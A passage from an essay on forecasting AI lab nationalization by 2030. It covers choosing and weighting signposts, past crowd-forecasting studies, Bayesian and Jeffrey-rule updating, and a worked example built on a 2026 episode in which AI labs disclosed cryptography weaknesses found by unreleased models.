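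The two groups found different things informative. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the same problem in an earlier project, where resolving one camp's uncertainties would often not have persuaded the other. A list of signposts written only by people who see partial control as a stepping stone to nationalization would probably have the same weakness. It might change their own forecasts a lot without changing the forecasts of people who see partial control as a substitute.

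All these scores depend on what people expect to believe later, which they may get wrong. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) instead used actual changes in market prices. They gave eight AI models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for one event in the next 30 days that should shift each price. They then compared the average price in the 24 hours before the event with the average in the 24 hours after. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Newer models might do better, but the result suggests that finding informative events is hard even for a system that can write clear questions about them.

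Small differences in a question's wording mattered a lot. One market was about whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. Charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and moved it by 0.002 bits. Similarly, a signpost that requires a court to uphold an order about training could miss most of the information, which would arrive when officials issued the order.

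Dai and colleagues also noticed that many high-scoring questions from another model, GPT-5.4, were about announcements and statements of intent. These coincided with price movements but seemed to be weaker evidence about the final outcome. That is a reason to be cautious when using market movements to set weights, such as the June 2026 jump in bets on a government stake in OpenAI.

### What Foretell expected in 2020

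A forecaster who wants to test weights before 2030 needs questions that resolve sooner. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, proposed question clusters, which are groups of resolvable short-term questions whose answers together make one long-term story more plausible than another. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) recommend combining such forecasts with scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures. They argue, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), that scenarios alone are often too broad to be useful and forecasts alone too narrow.

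Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version on its crowd-forecasting site, Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) starts with three scenarios for 2025. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions between the United States and China rise while the AI industry declines. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", both tensions and the industry grow. The paper omits a fourth combination, lower tensions and a weaker industry, because it was considered unlikely.

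They broke each scenario into predictors, the trends that should come before it, and chose one or more measurable quantities, or metrics, for each predictor. Forecasters then predicted the metrics. To put the answers on one scale, Page and colleagues calculated the trend departure:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) ÷ width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

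The crowd's forecast for trade between the United States and China in 2021 was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9 times that width.

Four metrics measured rising tensions: falling trade (0.9), fewer visas for highly skilled Chinese workers (1.1), worse public opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace (0). Their simple average is 0.6. The average rises to 0.8 if trade gets 50% of the weight, visas and public opinion get 20% each, and flights get 10%, so in this case the weights changed the size of the signal but not its direction.

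| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Pentagon spending on AI research | +0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Commercial investment in AI research | +0.2 | Against | For | For |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | For | Against | Not used |
| Remote work in technology | +5.2 | Against | For | Not used |

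Page and colleagues concluded that one of the two scenarios with rising tensions was most likely, with mild evidence for the Tense Economic-Security Balance. They declined to combine the predictors into a score for each scenario, because that would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them. They were right to be careful, because one metric, remote software jobs, would have decided the result. Adding up the departures for each scenario and subtracting those against it gives 4.3 for Virtually Integrated, 1.0 for the Tense Economic-Security Balance and −4.3 for Domestic & Securitized.

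By 2025 the world looked most like the Tense Economic-Security Balance. The American AI industry was booming, and in April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. So the crude sum would have picked a scenario that was badly wrong about China, while counting the predictors for and against each scenario would have picked the right one.

One correct choice among three scenarios is weak evidence for any method, and the details were less accurate. Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, attributed the boom to the pandemic making the public familiar with automation, and mentioned driverless cars, robotics and health screening. Chatbots and the models behind them mattered far more. Aiken and Page also expected friction between the Pentagon and technology companies over hiring and trade, but the major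 clash, in 2026, was over how the military could use Anthropic's model.

The crowd did better on the individual metrics. When 16 of them had resolved, CSET found that the crowd's average error was 0.28 on the trend-departure scale, compared with 0.54 for the projections from past data. The crowd won on nine metrics, lost on two and roughly tied on five. Some questions stayed open during the period they asked about, so a few forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

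The crowd's forecast for remote software jobs was one of its successes. On the question that had resolved, it predicted a departure of 1.7, and the actual figure was 1.6. The forecast was excellent, but the metric was a poor signpost for relations with China. Scoring only the accuracy of short-term forecasts would have missed this problem, because the mistake was in how the metric was assumed to relate to the scenario.

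### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley, five years on

The second Foretell study covered a topic much closer to partnership between the government and AI labs. In *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) asked how the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley would change over five years. Page interviewed and surveyed 17 people with a professional interest in the question. Ten expected the relationship to improve, five expected no change and two expected it to decline. According to CSET's *What is the future of the DoD-Silicon Valley relationship?*, participants included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the defense contractor Anduril.

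The interviews produced two measures of the relationship (contracts and access to talent) and six factors that might affect it: Chinese military aggression, Chinese technology, the strength of American technology companies, political polarization, distrust of the military and government, and employee protests. Page chose 19 metrics to represent them. By November 2021, 382 forecasters had made more than 2,700 forecasts. Page compared these with the forecasts of the 17 participants.

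The purpose was to find out why participants disagreed. Two people might expect different amounts of Chinese aggression, or expect the same amount but disagree about its effect. Participants mostly agreed about the effects of five of the six factors. The exception was the strength of the technology sector, which 24 percent thought would help the relationship and 29 percent thought would harm it.

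The optimists and the rest made significantly different forecasts on three of the 19 metrics, and each time the crowd was closer to the less optimistic group. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the 5 percent test by chance, so three significant differences are suggestive at best.

| Metric for 2024 | Optimists | Others | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military | 28% | 31% | 31% |
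| Annual revenue of five large technology companies | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Pentagon contracts with those companies | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

On the first two metrics, the crowd's forecasts were closer to those of the more accurate group but still far from the actual figures. Gallup found in 2024 that 61 percent of Americans had high confidence in the military, so nearly 40 percent had less. The five companies reported combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion.

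The optimists may still have been right about the relationship. Page defined an improvement as more exchange of technology, information and talent, and the classified-network agreements of May 2026 surely amount to more exchange than in 2021. But the department had also blacklisted Anthropic, and an average across the sector does not show that break. None of the 19 metrics covered limits on how the military could use a company's models. Page acknowledged that participants had raised other important factors that were hard to measure, such as AI regulation and the Pentagon's culture.

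The study's distinction between two kinds of disagreement is probably its most useful part for forecasting nationalization. Two forecasters who disagree about whether Congress will pass a bill will eventually see what happens, but if they disagree about whether the bill would make a takeover more or less likely, its passage will move their forecasts further apart.

### Equal weights or expert weights

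Page and colleagues' example of reweighting raises the question of whether expert weights are worth having, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives reasons for doubt. It describes a study that used test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how professors would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. When the three measures were put on a common scale and weighted equally, the predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.38 when weights fitted to past data were applied to new cases. It was 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments, though only 23 students could be used for that comparison.

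Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they find. In another study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the features the doctors had recorded did.

According to Dawes, weights fitted to data start to beat equal weights only with about 15 or 20 cases for each predictor, so the eight signposts in the running example would need 120 to 160 cases. No such cases exist, so the choice is between equal weights and weights set by judgment.

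Equal weights have two problems here. They work only if the forecaster knows whether each signpost makes nationalization more or less likely, and for several of these signposts that depends on whether partial control leads to a takeover or substitutes for one. They also work best when the predictors are about equally strong, but a senator's speech had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and a signed takeover law had one of 500.

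A reasonable compromise is to sort signposts into groups by judgment and keep the weights within each group close together. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a blog post that borrows Dawes's title, suggests letting weights vary slightly around equality, although its author had never tried it. For example, funding for a federal training team, a new power to block releases and an order to change a training run had illustrative ratios of 4, 5 and 8 for nationalization against partnership. The geometric mean of these ratios, the cube root of their product, is 5.4. Moving each ratio halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale gives 4.7, 5.2 and 6.6. The order to change a training run is still the strongest signpost, but the forecast depends less on a guess that it is exactly twice as strong as the funding.

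Dawes also describes bootstrapping, in which researchers fit a model to an expert's past judgments and then use the model in place of the expert. The model usually does better than the expert, perhaps because it applies the expert's rules more consistently. A forecaster could try this by estimating the probability of nationalization for a few dozen invented combinations of signposts, then working out which weights best fit those estimates. Surprising weights would at least show where the forecaster's stated views and actual judgments differ.

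### Choosing a set of signposts

A list can be poor even if every item on it is good. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, propose four criteria. The first two apply to individual signposts and the others to the whole list:

- **Relevance:** the signpost tracks the uncertainty that matters.
- **Observability:** people can measure it accurately and without too much random variation.
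- **Completeness:** the list covers every uncertainty that could change the decision.
- **Parsimony:** the list contains no more signposts than it needs.

Relevance and observability often conflict. Raso and colleagues illustrate this with an invented policy for Niamey, the capital of Niger, under which planners would raise the levees if serious floods became more frequent than once in 25 years. The most relevant measure is the largest flood of the past 25 years, but a single extreme year can dominate it. The average yearly peak over 15 years is steadier but less informative about extremes. In real river data from 1985 to 2013, the average began rising in 1997, which gave some early warning. The maximum didn't pass its threshold with confidence until 2012, but it was then better evidence that the levees were too low.

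In the running example, orders about training are highly relevant but hard to observe, while federal job advertisements for people who can train models are easy to observe but less relevant. It makes sense to watch one signpost of each kind.

Forecasters can easily check whether a list of signposts covers all three routes in the prior. A list of only threats, bills and orders doesn't cover a financial rescue, so it would need a signpost such as a lab's request for an emergency federal loan.

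Redundant signposts take up space, and Raso and colleagues warn that they can also create a false sense of confirmation. If a cabinet member's threat always leads to a Senate hearing, a forecaster who lists both will seem to have two pieces of evidence when there is only one. Raso and colleagues do suggest keeping an occasional extra signpost that could reveal a situation none of the hypotheses explains, such as a state government taking over a lab.

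*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* adds two criteria for lists that officials or managers will use: whether a signpost would convince them, and whether it fits the institutions that have to act on it.

### When people act on the list

Publishing a list of signposts can change the behavior the list is meant to track. Participants in the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) gave high priority to deciding how to guard and share forecasts that might cause harm.

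If investors treat early access as a sign of a stable partnership, a lab might give officials a token version of it to reassure investors, whatever the lab's real relationship with the government. Early access would then be about as common under every end state, so its likelihood ratios would fall towards 1.

Officials might avoid a signpost's threshold by buying 49 percent of a lab's votes, or by giving instructions about training in a private phone call instead of a formal order. If private calls cut the chance of a public order from 40 to 10 percent in futures with nationalization, the order's likelihood ratio for nationalization over partnership would fall from 8 to 2. The absence of an order would also be much weaker evidence against nationalization.

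Traders can profit by moving a price that other people use as evidence, and moving it is cheap in markets as thinly traded as those on AI nationalization. Page and colleagues raised a similar worry about forecasters who skew their answers to promote a policy, but they judged that the benefits outweighed the risk.

A forecast can also help to cause what it predicts. Dawes mentions a study in which couples recorded how often they argued and made love, and one participant decided to divorce after seeing the totals. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, concludes that researchers should ask about relationship quality first. In that study they asked afterwards, which may be one reason the records matched the couples' reported happiness so well.

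A forecast that an AI lab will be nationalized would most likely raise the chance of it happening by affecting the lab's finances. Suppose a widely reported forecast of 40 percent frightens investors, and the chance that the leading lab needs a rescue rises from 5 to 10 percent. If we use the figures behind the prior and take the extra five points from the probability of ordinary times, the probability of nationalization rises from about 10 to about 12 percent. The forecast would still be far too high, but if a takeover followed, the forecaster would get credit for predicting it.

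Some precautions take fairly little effort. Forecasters can favor signposts that are hard to fake, such as a federal budget, and define them by what officials can do instead of by the legal label. They can use the average market price over several weeks. They can also keep a few signposts secret until the forecast resolves, leaving a dated copy with a third party. Outsiders can't criticize signposts they can't see, so it is probably best to publish most of the list.

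### Fixing the weights in advance

Forecasters who choose weights after an event can make almost any development fit the view they already held. This procedure makes that harder:

1. Write down the resolution text, the date and the starting probabilities.
2. Give each signpost a threshold and a deadline, and name someone else to decide whether it has appeared. Drop any whose answer is nearly certain, as Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, advise for sub-questions generally.
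3. Record the chance of each signpost under each end state, and the assumption that gives it its direction.
4. Calculate the forecast with and without the signpost, and check that the average of the two, weighted by their chances, equals the starting forecast. For the committee vote, 0.24 × 25 + 0.76 × 5.3 is 10 percent, as it should be.
5. Rank the signposts by information value, remove near-duplicates, and make sure that each route to nationalization has at least one.
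6. Move the ratios within each group closer together, apply any discount for reversals once, and record the result as the weight.
7. Date the list and keep every version. A revised weight applies only to later events.

A written record of forecasts is useful even before any of them resolve. After Page's participants made their forecasts, new figures showed that annual funding for private technology companies had risen 25 percent in a quarter, well above what any of them expected. Without the written forecasts, they might not have noticed that the increase was surprising.

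### Scoring the weights later

The obvious test is to wait until the end of 2030 and see whether the updated forecast scored better than the original. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all three end states, so lower is better. The table shows the scores if the committee approves the bill and the forecaster moves from 10, 60 and 30 percent to 25, 50 and 25 percent.

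| End state in 2030 | Score without the update | Score with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 1.26 | 0.88 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Arm's-length relations | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The update improves the score only if nationalization happens, which is 25 percent likely after the vote. So even if the weight is right, the forecaster will probably score worse with the update than without it. The update is still correct because the large gain in the first row outweighs the small losses in the others, improving the score by 0.035 on average. But a forecaster cannot tell from one outcome whether a likelihood ratio should have been 3 or 1.

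Forecasters can test parts of the method sooner. In the running example, the chances of the eight signposts add up to about 2.2, so the forecaster expects about two to appear by the end of 2028. If six appear, the forecaster probably misjudged how active the government would be under any end state, though the test is less decisive if signposts tend to occur together. The test also can't show whether the signposts distinguish between the end states.

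To test that, a forecaster needs more outcomes. They can apply the same list separately to each leading lab, and to nearer-term questions such as whether officials will be able to veto releases by the end of 2028. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) shows a way to record the links between indicators and outcomes. It pairs the extinction question with four of the Forecasting Research Institute's indicators. Forecasters give one probability if the indicator event happens and another if it doesn't. Only the probability whose condition comes true can eventually be scored.

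*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for links that nobody can check for decades. This method grades people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, including which questions those forecasters find informative. It gives quick feedback but could reward people for repeating a shared mistake.

Past cases offer a harder test. One researcher could remove the names and outcomes from files on steel mills, oil companies, banks and other industries that officials threatened. A second researcher, who doesn't know the outcomes, could then record which signposts appeared in each file. The test should compare expert weights with equal weights and with a forecast that never changes. If expert weights don't predict the outcomes better than both, there is little reason to trust them for AI labs.

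## Updating when signals point in different directions

By the end of 2028, a forecaster following the running example will probably have several developments to weigh, and they are unlikely to all point in the same direction. The forecaster can handle this with the ordinary Bayes' rule, applying it to one development after another.

### Four signposts, one at a time

Suppose the forecaster chose four rows of the likelihood table in advance and starts from a prior of 10 percent for nationalization, 60 percent for partnership and 30 percent for arm's-length relations. By the end of 2028, the leading lab has shown officials its new models before release, but the government has barred it from defense contracts. A congressional committee has approved the bill to block releases, with votes from both parties. Officials have not publicly ordered the lab to change a training run.

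The table shows how many of 10,000 possible futures still match the developments so far. The figures in brackets are the chances of each development under nationalization, partnership and arm's-length relations.

| Development | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's-length relations | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 10 / 60 / 30% |
| Early access to models (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | 900 | 5,400 | 900 | 12.5 / 75 / 12.5% |
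| Ban on defense contracts (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | 90 | 540 | 180 | 11 / 67 / 22% |
| Committee approval (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 54 | 108 | 36 | 27 / 55 / 18% |
| No order about training (0.6, 0.95, 0.99) | 32 | 103 | 36 | 19 / 60 / 21% |

After the early access, for example, 900 of the 7,200 remaining futures end in nationalization, or 12.5 percent. The ban then favors arm's-length relations, the vote favors nationalization, and the lack of an order about training counts against it. Taking the steps in a different sequence would not change the last line. The likelihoods already refer to the situation at the end of 2030, so the forecaster should not discount the result again for reversals.

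The probability of partnership ends at 60 percent, where it started, after rising to 75 and falling to 55. Of the other two outcomes, nationalization was at first a third as likely as arm's-length relations and is now almost as likely.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Those four developments are invented, but in December 2026 forecasters had a real one to weigh in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transactions and private messages secret. It matches no row of the table.

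On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive federal systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA explained that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day. Three days of speculation followed, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

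On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which said that researchers at the two labs, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the US post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The labs had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

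The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements as coordinated and as an attempt to avoid a repeat of the week's confusing warnings.

The forecaster estimates how likely each part of this evidence would be under each of the three outcomes. The numbers below are illustrative, and each is the probability of that part given that outcome and the parts above it.

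| Part of the episode | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's-length relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models find a serious weakness in cryptography now in use | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The labs tell the government first and consult it on disclosure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The labs withhold their methods | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The labs announce the findings in their own names | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
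| **All four (product)** | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.076 |

A dangerous capability is one of the likelier triggers for a government takeover, so the discovery slightly favors nationalization. Telling the government first favors partnership over arm's-length relations, but this evidence is weaker because security researchers normally warn the owner of a flawed system before they tell the public, and the US government owns many of these systems. Withholding the methods is not evidence either way, because a lab would want to keep them from criminals whatever its relationship with officials. The public announcement is mild evidence against nationalization, because officials who were moving towards control of the labs might have classified the findings and spoken for them.

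Multiplying the prior by the last row gives 12 percent for nationalization, 66 percent for partnership and 22 percent for arm's-length relations. That is a small change for an event that alarmed markets around the world, because most of the alarm was about what the models could do, while the three end states differ much more in who controls the models.

The forecaster chose these likelihoods after the event, so it is sensible to ask someone who expects a different outcome to fill in the same table, and to check whether the two products have similar ratios.

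### Reports that share a cause

The labs' disclosure produced several pieces of news. The NSA issued its advisory on 2 December, the Financial Times reported the next day that AI models had found the flaws, a British agency confirmed the discovery, and the labs published their statement. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the labs' statement confirmed the newspaper's report, and the NSA had briefed the British agency.

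A forecaster who treated these as four independent signals, each with the ratios from the table above, would put nationalization at 17 percent, partnership at 76 percent and arm's-length relations at 7 percent. The correct figure for arm's-length relations is 22 percent. The later reports made it more certain that the discovery was real, but they added almost no evidence about how the labs and the government deal with each other.

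The general rule for two signals A and B, where the vertical bar means "given", is:

P(A and B | end state) = P(A | end state) × P(B | A, end state)

The second factor is the chance of B in futures with the same end state where A has already occurred. Suppose a House committee approves the bill to block releases, and a Senate committee then approves a matching bill. Either vote alone would have the same likelihoods as before, 0.6 and 0.2. But senators are more willing to act after a House vote, so the Senate committee might then approve its bill in 80 percent of the nationalization futures and 60 percent of the others.

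| | Nationalization | Other end states | Ratio | Forecast from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both votes, treated as independent | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 9 | 50% |
| Both votes, with the dependence | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 4 | 31% |

Ignoring the dependence between the two votes adds 19 percentage points to the forecast. If the Senate committee always copied the House, its vote would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the forecast would stay at 25 percent, its level after the House vote.

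The test for dependence has to hold the end state fixed. Two signposts that both favor nationalization will tend to occur together across all futures for that reason alone, which is harmless. Dependence is a problem when learning of one signpost would change the forecaster's estimate of the other even if the forecaster already knew the end state.

Forecasters can also see a common cause where none exists. On 2 December, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advice as a response to papers Anthropic had released that week. Those papers weakened the mathematical case for two of the post-quantum standards. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses were unrelated to the papers. A reader who merged the two sets of discoveries would have underestimated the evidence that AI was becoming good at breaking codes.

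A forecaster also shouldn't ignore independent signals for fear of double counting. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people fail to see that two weak signals of a rare event can add up to strong evidence for it. If an event has a 1 percent chance, one signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the chance only to 9 percent, and people may dismiss that signal. A second independent signal of the same strength raises the chance to 50 percent.

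### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain reports

So far the forecaster has known whether each development occurred, but reports about the NSA's role in the discoveries were much less certain. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause work that might help break encryption, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. The next day, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

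The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence of this kind. The forecaster works out two forecasts, one for the case in which the event happened and one for the case in which it did not, and averages them:

new P(end state) = q × P(end state | event) + (1 − q) × P(end state | no event)

Here *q* is the probability that the event happened, after taking all the reports into account.

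Suppose labs would agree to such a pause in 40 percent of the futures that end in nationalization, 30 percent of those that end in partnership and 10 percent of those that end in arm's-length relations. The pause is only 1.3 times as likely under nationalization as under partnership, because a request that labs accept is fairly normal between partners. The forecaster starts from the probabilities of 12, 66 and 22 percent reached after the joint statement and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the pause happened.

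| | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's-length relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the pause happened | 17.6% | 74.1% | 8.2% |
| If it did not | 9.7% | 63.2% | 27.1% |
| **Weighted average (70% and 30%)** | 15.3% | 70.9% | 13.9% |

Treating the reports as certain would have given the figures in the first row, and dismissing them would have left the forecast at 12, 66 and 22 percent.

The rule assumes that the reports matter only as evidence of whether the pause happened. If an official had leaked the story to prepare the public for stricter control, the forecaster would have to treat the leak itself as a separate signal.

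The value of *q* also needs some support. Before reading any reports, the forecaster would have given the pause a 27 percent chance, the average of the three likelihoods weighted by the forecast. Going from 27 to 70 percent means treating the reports, including the denial, as about 6.4 times as likely if the pause happened. That seems plausible because several news organizations ran similar stories, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking research. The labs also argued in their own statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, which they would have had less reason to say if nobody had asked them to slow down.

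The denial should have only a modest effect, because a secretive agency might well dispute a true report. If the NSA would dispute the report in 85 percent of cases with no pause and 50 percent of cases with one, its denial lowers the probability of a pause from 80 percent to 70 percent. The probability of nationalization then falls by less than one percentage point.

Jeffrey's rule gives some protection against double counting, because *q* reflects all the evidence so far. If another story cites the same two people, it adds no new evidence, so *q* stays at 70 percent. A forecaster who instead multiplied the odds by 6.4 again would become 94 percent sure of the pause.

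The pause does not belong in the table's row for an order to change a training run, which has a ratio of 8, because the reports describe a request about one field of research. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant its further proposals as formal requirements.

### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

Two forecasters can both put nationalization at 10 percent for very different reasons. One has seen no new evidence since setting that prior. The other also started at 10 percent, but then saw officials order the lab to change a training run. Such an order is eight times as likely in futures with nationalization as in futures without it, so the forecast rose to 47 percent. Congress then forbade such orders, which is equally strong evidence against nationalization, and the forecast returned to 10 percent.

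The second forecast is less certain because each ratio of 8 is a judgment, and a reasonable person might have said 4 or 16. With that much uncertainty in both, their combined ratio could be anywhere from 1/4 to 4, which gives a forecast of 3 to 31 percent. If the prior can also vary over the earlier range of 4 to 23 percent, the forecast could be anywhere from 1 to 54 percent. The forecaster who has seen no signals still has a range of 4 to 23 percent. Both forecasters should publish a range next to the 10 percent, since the single number doesn't show the difference in uncertainty.

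When evidence conflicts, the most useful next step is to recheck it. If a law and an order point in different directions, for example, the forecaster should check whether the law came later and covers the order, and whether the same officials were behind both. One answer might cancel a signal entirely and move the forecast by tens of percentage points. When there is no evidence, the forecaster should ask whether the signposts would be visible if they had occurred, and look for new ones if not.

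### When no end state fits

Signals sometimes conflict because the list of outcomes is poor. The December reports may be an example. According to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the NSA was considering government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look at any significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. That looks like the start of government control. But the voluntary White House accord of September relied on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Altman called encryption a special case.

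A simple check is to compare the chance of seeing two signals together with the product of their separate chances. If the joint chance is much lower, the signals tend not to occur together under most end states.

Suppose that by 2028 the clearances are compulsory, and that the government has renewed the voluntary accord for everything else. The forecaster gives compulsory clearances a 50 percent chance under nationalization, 10 percent under partnership and 2 percent under arm's-length relations. The chances of renewal are 10, 50 and 80 percent, respectively. Under the original prior, the overall chance is 11.6 percent for the clearances and 55 percent for the renewal. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be the product, 6.4 percent, but it is only 4.0 percent. For the four signposts in the first worked update, the product is 2.1 percent and the joint chance is 1.7 percent,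 a much milder conflict. A low joint probability proves little without such a comparison, because any detailed list of events is improbable.

The forecaster might then consider divided control, in which officials have the final say in a few security areas and the lab decides everything else. Suppose this scenario gets 10 of the 60 percentage points assigned to partnership, and each signal has a 60 percent chance of appearing under it.

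| | Prior | Chance of both signals | After both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 10% | 0.05 | 7% |
| Ordinary partnership | 50% | 0.05 | 35% |
| Divided control | 10% | 0.36 | 51% |
| Arm's-length relations | 30% | 0.016 | 7% |

The resolution texts would classify divided control as partnership if the other conditions held, so partnership as a whole stands at 86 percent. With three end states it would have been 75 percent, because the forecaster had imagined only ordinary partnership and set its likelihoods too low. Partnership was too broad an end state for a single column of likelihoods.

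A badly defined end state causes a different problem. If a lab needed officials' approval for any training run meant to improve a model's code-breaking, evaluators might know all the facts and still disagree about whether the government decided what the lab trains, and more evidence about officials' behavior would not settle the disagreement. Clearer wording would fix this in future forecasts, but the existing forecast keeps its original wording.

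A forecaster who adds outcomes freely can explain anything. A new outcome should therefore start with a modest prior, and the forecaster should state how much probability it takes from the others and which later events would count against it. For example, divided control would look less likely if the White House made the whole accord legally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this in September.

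### How people update in practice

People tend to err predictably when they update without doing the arithmetic. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) tested the idea that people usually know which way to move but not how far, so they make a medium-sized change whether the news is weak or strong.

In the basic experiment, 500 participants saw one card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated which deck it came from. Almost everyone updated in the right direction. Participants overreacted when the chance of drawing a deck's more common suit was below three in five, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and underreacted when it was higher. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. A follow-up with unequal starting chances had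 the same result, although participants also gave slightly too little weight to those chances.

The pattern also appeared outside card games. Another 500 participants, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning after various plays. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

For real markets, Augenblick and colleagues could not calculate the correct probability, so they compared movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability, so it is highest at 50 percent and zero when the outcome is known. If people update correctly, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. The data covered about 260,000 sporting events, with over five million bets, and roughly 20 years of options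 on the S&P 500 share index. In both datasets, prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end.

A forecast about 2030 is in the early stage, when most news is weak evidence. A Defense Production Act threat, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, should raise the probability of nationalization from 10 to 12 percent. A forecaster who treated the threat as twice as strong, which means squaring the ratio, would raise it to 15 percent. Making this error once is harmless, but repeating it for ten threats in a year would badly distort the forecast. Later, the danger is that a forecaster tired of false alarms will update too little when officials finally give an order about training.

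Two other papers give further reasons to expect overreaction here. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when judging the current state but overreacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model that predicts overreaction in complex settings with noisy signals, and AI policy in 2026 fits that description.

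*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) studied a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to make rare, large changes or restate their original view. Frequent updaters also knew more about the subject and took in more information, so their small changes may partly reflect effort rather than cause accuracy.

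An experiment makes it somewhat more plausible that smaller, more frequent updates improve accuracy. The researchers explained in Scientific American that they gave an hour of training to about half of the participants, chosen at random. The trained group then updated in smaller and more frequent steps and was more accurate than the control group. Training could have improved accuracy in other ways, so this does not prove that the smaller steps were responsible.

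Forecasters should make small changes when the evidence is weak and larger ones when it is strong. A forecaster who limited every change to three points would still be below 15 percent after the president signed a takeover law. Small changes are also not enough if they are rare. The participants in the 2025 workshop barely changed their estimates after discussion, and they revised them only once.

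### The April 2026 price swing

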